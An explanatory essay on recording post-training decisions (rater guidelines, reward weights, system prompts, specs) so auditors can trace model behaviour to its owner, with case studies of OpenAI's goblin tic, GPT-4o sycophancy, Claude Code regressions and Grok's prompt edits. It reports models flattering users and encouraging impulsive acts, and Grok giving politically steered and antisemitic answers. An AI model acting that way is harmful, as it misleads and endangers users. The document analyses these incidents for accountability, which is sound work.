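# Keeping records of post-training decisions so that auditors can trace a model's behavior to its owner

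## Where decisions enter post-training

A large language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model most of its knowledge. The resulting model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions, refuse requests or keep to a tone. Developers add these behaviors in post-training, which covers all later training and configuration that shapes how the model behaves, from the first round of fine-tuning to the instructions that a company places before every conversation in a finished product.

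People make decisions throughout post-training. When a deployed model does something harmful or odd, an auditor may want to follow the behavior back to a version of the model, then to a change, and finally to a decision and its owner, the named person or role answerable for it. This path, called a trace, depends on a decision record, an entry that states what changed, why, and on what evidence, as well as who made the change and who approved it.

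An imaginary developer's users find its assistant cold, so the staff agree that it should answer warmly but not praise work beyond its merits. They will probably write this rule first into a behavior specification, or spec, a document stating how the model should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic's is a constitution. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert distinguishes Anthropic's 2022 constitution, a list of principles that the training process sampled to produce data, from the Model Spec, which states the intended result. He thinks the two methods are converging, but the difference still matters for tracing, because a new sentence about warmth can alter the model directly if the training process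 uses the document, whereas a sentence in a statement of intent has no effect until somebody builds data or rewards to match.

### The pipeline, step by step

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard sequence as supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning against that model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the company updates ChatGPT, adds the reviews that come before launch. In practice, teams return to earlier stages as they revise preference data and safety policies. For reasoning and agent work, they often skip preference tuning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

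**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate example answers. People decide who writes the examples, which ones to keep, and what share of the data each kind makes up. Our developer might commission 2,000 conversations in which the assistant acknowledges that a user is upset before it offers advice. This step produces a dataset of prompts and answers, a configuration file for the training run, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at that point).

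**Preference data** come from raters who read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Their written instructions, the rater guidelines, have to turn the warmth rule into something raters can apply, for example by saying whether a warm answer with a small error is better than a curt one without. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, which the developer and an outside data vendor agree on once they have a contract. The choice of scale is also a decision. Raters may mark their preference on five or eight points, but developers have often reduced the mark to a win or loss before training on it, so an answer that was only slightly warmer counts as much as one that was far better. The obvious files to keep are the guidelines and the table of comparisons.

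What the guidelines leave out can matter as much as what they include. Raters tend to like agreement and flattery, and Lambert points out that developers' criteria often don't cover such biases. If our developer's guidelines mention warmth but omit flattery, the model may learn to flatter without anyone having decided that it should. An auditor would then have no decision to trace, and the best available evidence would be the version of the guidelines that the raters used.

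**Reward models and AI graders** extend these judgments to answers that no person has read. A reward model learns from the comparisons to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and outputs a score. An AI grader scores answers against written criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends weighting those criteria so that factual correctness counts more than style, but someone must decide how much more. Developers can also drop the human raters. In an interview that Lambert quotes, Amanda Askell of Anthropic described writing out a character trait, having the model generate relevant questions and answers, and then having it rank the answers against the trait. With this method, the wording of the warmth rule directly affects the data, and changing one adjective could shift many rankings. The files are the reward model, the rubric or trait description, and the grader's prompt.

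**Reinforcement learning** has the model write answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually combine several reward signals. In the simplest form, the total for an answer is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … − βD

where each r is the score from one signal, each w is that signal's weight, D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Suppose a warm answer scores 0.9 for warmth and 0.6 for correctness, while a cooler one scores 0.3 and 0.8. Leave the drift penalty aside. With weights of 0.2 on warmth and 0.8 on correctness, the cooler answer wins by 0.70 to 0.66. Move the weights to 0.3 and 0.7 and the warm answer wins, 0.69 to 0.65. A change of one tenth has reversed which answer training reinforces, and it may occupy a single line of a configuration file. Logs and further checkpoints accumulate around that line.

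In **launch review**, the developer decides whether the new model should replace the old one. OpenAI lists automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experienced staff, safety tests, and A/B tests, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their reactions. These steps produce scores and dashboards that are kept, but the reasoning used to weigh them against each other is more easily lost. For example, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in 2025 because user tests were good, although some of its testers felt that something was slightly off. At our developer, two testers might find the new warmth cloying, and a launch manager might overrule them in a meeting.

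**The system prompt** is text that the deployed product places before the user's messages. A product team can add "be warm and encouraging" in an afternoon and remove it the next day, without any training. OpenAI once made such an edit late on a Sunday night to dampen a behavior, whereas restoring the earlier model took about 24 hours. The file is short and easy to keep, but it is also easy to overwrite. An auditor investigating a warm answer needs the prompt early, because the tone can come from either the prompt or the trained weights. One way to tell which is to instruct the model to break character. In experiments that Lambert summarizes, models given that instruction easily dropped personas set by a system prompt but kept those trained into the weights.

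### What changed, why, and who answers for it

An auditor can ask what changed in any of these files, why it changed, and who is responsible for the change. For the imaginary developer, full answers might look like this.

| Step | What changed | Why | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 2,000 warm conversations added | Users in distress complained of cold replies | Head of training data |
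| Rater guidelines | "If both are accurate, prefer the warmer" | Raters were splitting such cases at random | Model behavior lead |
| Reward weights | Warmth raised from 0.2 to 0.3 | Warmth faded during reinforcement learning | Research lead who approved the run |
| Launch | New version released to all users | User preference outweighed two testers' doubts | Launch manager |
| System prompt | "Encouraging" deleted | Complaints about flattery | Product manager |

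Ordinary engineering tools fill the second column well. Version control systems such as Git keep every saved version of a text file, with the date and the name of whoever saved it. Experiment trackers do something similar for training runs. MLflow, an open-source tracker, can automatically log parameters, code versions, metrics and output files. It also has a field for a note describing the run, but unlike MLflow's other system tags, this field stays empty unless somebody fills it in.

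Software developers attach a short message to each saved change, or commit, and these messages are the best evidence of how often people record a reason when a tool gives them a place for it. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, examined almost 1,600 messages from five popular open-source Java projects. About 44% lacked either a summary of the change or a reason for it, even though the researchers accepted a link to a bug report as a reason and excused cases where the reason was obvious, such as a corrected typo. *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel* (2024) examined one component of Linux, the code that stops programs when a computer runs out of memory. Messages there almost always included a rationale, which took up around 60% of the text on average. Neither study looked at teams that train language models, so the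 percentages may not carry over. But both groups had the same kind of place to write a reason, which suggests that a project's habits matter more than its tools.

The third question is the hardest to answer from existing records. Git shows who changed the reward weights, but that person may be an engineer who typed 0.3 because a colleague asked for it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that the usual tooling often omits who approved a change, under what conditions and for what reasons. The evidence that does exist tends to be scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. They also concede that even a complete record of events does not establish that one caused another. If a model's warmth rose a week after someone changed the weights, the log gives an auditor reason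 to suspect the change, but confirming it still requires an experiment.

### Why responsibility spreads

Even with good records, a behavior may have no single author. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this in 1996 as the problem of many hands, one of four barriers to accountability in a computerized society. (The phrase is older; the online text *The Problem of Many Hands* lists a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson about public officials.) When many people contribute to a system that causes harm, the most visible cause may be far from where somebody made the decision. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes the levels at which she saw this happen. Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers build separate parts. The finished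 system also depends on other software and hardware, which may fail in their own ways.

OpenAI reports that a ChatGPT update often combines many minor adjustments, which staff test independently and then merge into one model. If five teams each made a defensible change that added a little warmth, the merged model could flatter users, and none of the teams might feel responsible. Somebody therefore has to own the combination, in addition to the owners of each adjustment.

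When a developer buys comparison data from an outside labeling firm, the people who made the comparisons work for another company. In the arrangement Lambert describes, data arrive in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches while both sides are still narrowing down what they want. A researcher and the vendor's project manager may therefore settle the working meaning of "warm" during this calibration, after the guidelines have gone out.

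Training a model on earlier models' outputs carries past decisions into the new model. OpenAI's fine-tuning examples come partly from existing models, and its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a verbal habit rewarded for one optional personality could spread through reused outputs. Cooper and colleagues call the general pattern a recursive turn in the problem, since a model built from earlier models inherits a component that was already the work of many people. For the warmth rule, the relevant decision might predate the current model. The records of this year's training would contain a dataset and its source, but the reason for its tone would be in the files of a retired model.

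Software now makes some post-training decisions. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) describes post-training as a recipe of linked choices about data and training settings, and surveys methods that delegate part or all of the design to AI agents. If an agent tries forty recipes and selects the one that raises the warmth weight, no engineer chose that number. The agent still isn't its owner, because, as Cooper and colleagues hold, computers lack moral agency and so cannot bear blame. The owners are the people who set the agent's objective, fixed the range of its search and accepted the result.

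Despite these difficulties, they consider tracing harms through models built on other models "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". That seems right for most of the cases above, provided that somebody recorded the connections at the time, since reconstructing them from memory two models later is harder.

### Who audits, and who gets to see

Cooper and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can demand explanations, pass judgment and sometimes impose sanctions. Three kinds of auditor can take part in such a forum, and the less access they have to the developer's staff, the more they rely on written records. Internal auditors work for the developer, so they can ask the colleague who changed the reward weights, but they depend on the company whose conduct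 they examine. External auditors are independent specialists who see confidential material by agreement. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that external auditors should have deep and secure access to training processes, governance records and staff. They report that developers now grant access through one-off contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Regulatory auditors act for a public authority, and the law determines what they may demand.

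A developer can do all of this without publishing its files, as long as it records each decision where an authorized reviewer can find it. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full audit report, while the public receives a summary or a redacted version. The underlying decision records could stay confidential throughout.

A developer can also publish its spec without a full record of its decisions. OpenAI keeps the source text of its Model Spec in a public repository and said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it planned to post new versions there regularly. If our developer did the same, anyone could compare two versions and find the date the sentence about warmth appeared. The comparison would not show which datasets or reward weights, if any, followed from that sentence. Lambert, an enthusiast for published specs, similarly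 complains that outsiders currently cannot tell whether laboratories do what their documents describe.

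## What public investigations have managed to trace

Outsiders learn most about post-training decisions when something goes wrong in public and the developer explains it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, have all published such explanations since early 2025, and journalists have added to several of them. These accounts show how far someone without access to a company's files can trace a behavior back through a model version, a change and a decision to an owner. The companies wrote about themselves, usually after users had complained, so their explanations reflect what each developer found and chose to publish.

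### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increase caused little alarm.

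After GPT-5.4 the numbers rose again, and this time the staff found that the goblins clustered among certain users. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses shows how lopsided that is:

Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 ≈ 0.342

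Ratio: 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

This pointed to the personality, but not necessarily to training. Nerdy also had its own system prompt, with instructions to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness, and that alone might have produced goblins. OpenAI's researchers therefore used Codex, the company's coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared how the reward signals had scored answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher. The figure doesn't show how large the advantage was in each dataset.

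The model also mentioned goblins in answers without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with that prompt. The company tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. It attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favors playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Staff then reuse some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforces the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing the two words. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

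The reward comparison is fairly strong evidence because it holds the task constant. The evidence that the behavior spread from Nerdy training is weaker. Such transfer would make the two rates rise together, but so would anything else that affected both, and OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained a model without the reward and measured how often goblins appeared. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) makes transfer more plausible. In its experiments, eliciting one trait in a model also shifted traits that nobody targeted, in ways that were structured but hard to predict. However, much of this spillover did not depend on which trait the researchers had chosen, so some of what looks like the effect of a particular reward may be general drift from further training.

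The same experiments suggest that an auditor cannot reliably work backwards from a behavior alone. An auditor could train a model on the odd behavior and see which harmless traits increase with it, on the assumption that training on those traits would also increase the behavior. This reverse test predicted spillover reasonably well for one reinforcement learning method (a correlation of 0.56) but poorly for supervised fine-tuning (0.18). An auditor would do better to start with a list of the rewards the developer used.

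OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees who tested that model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* described the ban, which appeared in instructions that OpenAI had posted with Codex's source code. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted it on April 28. It prohibited mentioning creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. OpenAI did not publicly explain the reason for the ban until the next day.

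The public trace runs from the behavior through several model versions to one reward signal, but it covers only part of the decision behind that signal. Somebody chose to train for a nerdy personality and designed a reward to encourage it, but OpenAI says it rewarded goblins "unknowingly". The company does not explain how its staff checked the reward before using it or who accepted it, and the post lists only OpenAI as its author.

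### GPT-4o and the decision to launch

OpenAI had been more forthcoming about a decision a year earlier. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, April 28.

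OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update was meant to make the default personality more intuitive and effective. OpenAI's longer account, published on May 2, identified possible causes. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

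Adding a new signal can make training favor flattery even if the primary signal stays the same. The numbers in this example are invented because OpenAI has not published its signal weights. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.6 on the primary signal and a flattering answer scores 0.5, so training favors the honest one. Adding a thumbs-up signal with a weight of 0.3, on which they score 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, brings the totals to 0.75 and 0.77, and training starts to favor flattery. An auditor who checked only the primary signal's weight would find no change.

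The company called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". It added that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. It gave no measurements of how much each change contributed, which is hard to establish when changes interact, so its explanation traces the behavior only to a group of possible causes.

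The launch is much better documented. Automated evaluations looked good, and OpenAI let favorable user tests outweigh the doubts of some expert testers, a choice it later called "the wrong call". None of its launch checks measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to back them up. A reader can see the alternatives, the evidence for each and the reason for the choice, but not who made it, because OpenAI uses "we" throughout.

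*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) came closer to tracing decisions to individuals. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of an update, and that one, known internally as HH, did best in A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate people and to keep conversations going. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. The reporters say that performance metrics took priority in the final decision, but they do not name the person who made it. Turley may have overseen the update without approving its release, so an auditor should not assume the decision was his.

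The reporters' account also differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true, for instance if the channel was not a formal part of testing. The dated messages would show what the team had warned about before the launch and how widely that warning was shared.

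OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, but CEO Sam Altman soon wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was among them. If the thumbs-up signal arrived only with the April update, as OpenAI's account suggests, at least one earlier change must have contributed to the flattery already present in March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding. The public knows even less about who made this second decision about the same behavior.

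OpenAI promised afterwards to explicitly approve model behavior for each launch. It also conceded that its release notes had too little information about the changes. An explicit approval should leave the approver's name in the company's files, although outsiders cannot check this.

### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become less intelligent. Three separate changes had caused the problems they noticed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, gives the date of each change.

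| Change | When it was live | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

None of these changes involved new training. Anthropic quickly confirmed that its API, through which other companies use the same models, was unaffected. This narrowed the search to the product built around the models.

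The effort setting controls how long the model reasons. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen looked frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and told users in a dialog box. Most people kept the new setting, including many who would presumably have preferred better answers. Anthropic reversed the change after hearing from more customers.

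The second fault came from a change meant to make idle sessions cheaper for users to resume. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made a particular edit. Anthropic's engineers intended to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. Claude kept working but progressively lost the reasons for what it was doing, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. An auditor who read only the reason for the change would find nothing wrong with it, because the harm came from code that didn't do what the engineers intended.

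Anthropic introduced the length limits because Opus 4.7 was wordy. It added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and an ablation, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line at once. The drop is modest, and Anthropic says the line reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes, but this is the only one of the three faults for which the company published a measured effect.

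Only the effort change and the caching bug overlapped, for just under two weeks. The length limits arrived six days after engineers had fixed the bug. Users could not see these dates, so the trouble looked continuous to them. The overlap also meant that reversing the effort change was a misleading test of whether it had caused the complaints. When Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, the assistant would still have been forgetful in long-idle sessions for three more days, so an investigator watching the complaints could have concluded that effort had never been the problem. Each change affected a different slice of traffic, and the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that was hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

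Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One was a message-queuing experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff were therefore often using a product that behaved better than the one customers had. The change that caused the bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and it credits users who submitted specific, reproducible examples. To repeat this trace, an auditor would need the dates of the three faulty changes and a record of which experiments were running at the same time and which groups received each one.

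Meanwhile, the public had a much less complete explanation. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published on April 16, reported a popular theory that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to save computing power, and another that people had merely grown used to it. When asked about the complaints, Anthropic pointed to a March 6 post by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, about the effort setting. By April 16, Anthropic had reversed the effort change and fixed the caching bug. It added the length limits that day.

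Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny had explained the effort change by saying users thought Claude was consuming too many tokens, the units of text that count toward usage limits. In a forum comment posted under the name bcherny, he called the medium setting a sweet spot between intelligence, speed and cost for most users. He dated the change to March 3, a day earlier than Anthropic's later account. His reasons are broadly consistent with the official one, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, found that customers still suspected a shortage of computing power after the company published its findings. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models and that it documented the causes in full.

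The public evidence cannot establish the motive for the change, since lower effort saves computing power as well as time. A record written before March 4, listing the considerations and the evidence for each, would be more persuasive than any later statement. It would also show whether Cherny approved the change or only explained it. He is the closest the public has to a named owner for the effort setting, and the public has no comparable name for the other two changes.

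### Grok's unauthorized edits

In February 2025, Grok users traced a change in the chatbot's behavior to its system prompt, which xAI allowed them to read. Grok had begun leaving out sources critical of Donald Trump and of Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and users found an instruction in the prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the edit and said the company had reverted it. He attributed the edit to an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and had not asked anyone for confirmation, and he said Musk was not involved.

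eWeek adds two details from Babuschkin's posts. The employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the edit would help, and the code reviewers had missed it. The public therefore has the exact line, a motive and a partial description of the person who made the change. This comes close to a complete trace, but it leads to whoever carried out the edit. If reviewers could miss a new line in the prompt, somebody was answerable for how the reviews worked, and xAI did not name that person. VentureBeat quoted a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, who asked publicly whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review.

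Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained softer even after xAI removed the line, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism, although xAI said that the prompt had stayed the same. An outsider with only the prompt could not tell whether the cause was further training, some other control, or different material for Grok to draw on.

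On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball salaries or the name of HBO's streaming service. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, circumventing the company's review process. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised more checks and said it would publish its system prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the people involved.

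The May account is less detailed than the February one, giving no motive and no description of the employee. It also relies heavily on the word "unauthorized", which is a claim about who was entitled to make the decision. To test that claim, an auditor would need to know who could approve prompt edits that night and what the review system had logged. The extent of the damage is also uncertain. The next day Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

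Two months later, the company gave a much more technical explanation after Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on July 8. According to xAI's statement, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the chatbot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations and identified three lines as responsible. They told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a letter to members of Congress obtained by Jewish Insider, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, called the episode a bug and said it involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

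Another possible cause was xAI's edit to its published prompt over the July 4 weekend, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The timing favors xAI's explanation, since the worst posts came within a day of the code update. But the new line resembles one of the three old ones, and they may have reinforced each other. The natural test would have been to run the old instructions without the new line, but xAI's statement doesn't include such a result.

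The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a later experiment in which reporters gave Grok 41 political questions through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had published on different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer with the May 16 prompt, but with the July 6 prompt it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. This is good evidence that the prompt edits could shift Grok's politics. But the experiment could not have found the July fault, because xAI located that fault in the code that connects Grok to X, which the API bypasses.

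In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (July 21, 2025), members of both houses asked xAI which tests it ran before releasing updates, whether it had followed a different process in May and July, and why it had released the updates if there were warning signs. They did not ask which individuals had approved the updates.

### Where each trace stops

A company may have internal records of who approved a change even if it never names that person publicly. OpenAI's own posts mention neither HH nor the Slack channel about sycophancy, but its employees say both existed. A company may also have reasons to keep the name private. After Babuschkin described the employee behind the February edit, an OpenAI engineer quoted by VentureBeat accused xAI's management of "throwing an employee under the bus".

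Some internal records may yet come out in court. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (June 2026) reported a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former engineer who says he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about Grok's safety. The case is not about the prompt edits, but lawsuits like it can reveal messages that a company would not otherwise publish.

Until then, outsiders mostly know only the names of people who explained a change. The last column of the table lists those people because no better names are available. An auditor with access to the companies' files should be able to replace each entry with an owner. If the auditor can't, the record is missing, not just hidden from outsiders.

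| Case | Change found | Decision explained | Closest public name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Reward for the Nerdy personality | In part: the purpose of the reward, but not its approval | None |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several, including a thumbs-up reward; individual effects unknown | Yes: good user tests outweighed testers' doubts | Nick Turley, who oversaw the update |
| Claude Code, effort setting | Default lowered from high to medium | Yes: to reduce delays and token use | Boris Cherny, who explained it |
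| Claude Code, idle sessions | Bug that kept clearing earlier reasoning | Yes for the intended change; nobody chose the bug | None |
| Claude Code, length limits | One line in the system prompt | Yes: to make answers shorter | None |
| Grok, February 2025 | One line in the system prompt | In part: the employee's motive, as told by a cofounder | An unnamed former OpenAI employee |
| Grok, May 2025 | An edit to the system prompt | No: xAI called it unauthorized | None |
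| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions restored by a code update | No: xAI called it a bug and did not explain the update's purpose | Lily Lim, who explained it to Congress |

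## Recording rater guidelines and specification revisions

Most of the public traces ended at a reward signal, a product setting or a line in a system prompt. Many decisions about a model's behavior start earlier, as a sentence in a spec or in a developer's instructions to its raters. Developers can easily store every version of that sentence, but tracing its effect also requires a record of who read each version, how they interpreted it and which models were trained on their judgments.

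### What the record of a written rule should hold

Our imaginary developer told its raters, "If both are accurate, prefer the warmer." Some weeks later, staff noticed that raters were choosing answers that overpraised users' work, so they narrowed the rule. A complete record of that revision might look like this, although a real one would give names as well as job titles.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
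| Rule | Rater guideline 14, version 3; carries out the spec's clause on warmth |
| Old text | "If both are accurate, prefer the warmer." |
| New text | "If both are accurate, prefer the warmer, unless it praises the work more than the work deserves." |
| Dates | Approved March 2; sent to the labeling vendor March 4; raters began using it March 11; still in force |
| Reason | Raters were rewarding flattery, which the spec forbids |
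| Evidence | In 61 of 400 sampled comparisons, the preferred answer overpraised the user's work |
| Dissent | A data researcher argued that raters cannot judge the merits of specialist work; the approver accepted the risk and asked for a review after two batches |
| Author | Policy writer |
| Approver | Model behavior lead |
| Used by | Preference batches 7 to 10, AI grader prompt 5, assistant version 4.2 |

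The exact wording matters because a summary can hide the direction of a change. "Clarified warmth guidance" would describe this edit and its opposite equally well. With the old and new text side by side, an auditor can see the difference (a "diff" in programming) without reconstructing the document.

A revision can also take effect partway through a batch of comparisons. Suppose raters compare 2,000 pairs of answers each working day, and a new rule reaches them on a Wednesday morning. That week's batch will contain 4,000 comparisons made under the old rule and 6,000 made under the new one. If the developer records only the date the batch was delivered, an auditor will attribute all 10,000 to the new rule. Storing the guideline version with every comparison prevents this mistake.

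The reason and the evidence need separate entries because a sensible reason can rest on thin evidence. An auditor could reread the 61 comparisons and decide that half of them were fine. The dissent shows what the approver knew at the time, but it is also the entry developers will be most tempted to leave out, especially if they fear litigation. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was informative largely because it disclosed the testers' doubts.

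The last row is the hardest to fill in, because most of the information doesn't exist yet when the approver signs. Other teams have to add datasets, graders and model versions as they use the rule, and they will often forget unless the training software copies the rule's version number into every run. The row should also show when nobody used the rule. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased preference data probably never reach a final model. A badly worded guideline may therefore have done no harm, and an auditor who doesn't know it was never used could spend weeks investigating it.

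### How meaning shifts between the spec and the label

A spec clause usually passes through other documents before it affects training. At our developer, the original warmth rule might have changed along the way as follows.

| Link | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spec clause | "Answer warmly, but do not praise work beyond its merits." | |
| Rater guideline, version 2 | "If both are accurate, prefer the warmer." | A standard for one answer became a comparison of two, and the limit on praise disappeared |
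| AI grader prompt | "Score the warmth of this answer from 1 to 10." | Accuracy disappeared too, and more warmth always scores higher |
| Label | Answer A beats answer B | The rater's reason disappeared, and so did the margin |

A developer can end up rewarding flattery that its spec forbids, even if nobody disobeyed an instruction. A guideline writer might shorten a clause of the spec, and an engineer might then turn the guideline into something a grader can score. An auditor with only the spec and the labels would see the contradiction but couldn't tell who introduced it, so each document needs its own record and a reference to the version of the document it was based on.

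Asking raters to compare answers instead of judging them against a standard causes problems even when the guideline is well written. Lambert explains that the chosen answer in preference data is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. If both answers flatter the user and the rating scale doesn't allow ties, the rater has to prefer a flattering answer. Our developer could let raters reject both answers and record how often they do.

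Real specs contain qualifications that are easy to lose in the same way. In OpenAI's Model Spec, the rule against lying addresses a possible conflict with the rule on warmth: the model should be polite but stop short of white lies that could amount to sycophancy. The Model Spec also gives each rule an authority level, which determines who can override it. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a default rule against abuse. A rater who sees neither the request nor the developer's instructions can't tell whether the default still applied, so the record should show how much of the conversation the raters saw.

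Some labels have no guideline because applications often collect preferences from ordinary users, who press a thumbs-up button or choose between two answers without reading any instructions. For those labels, the developer can only record what the screen looked like and who saw it. Leaving the guideline field blank could send an auditor looking for a document that never existed.

### Contractors and clarifications in chat

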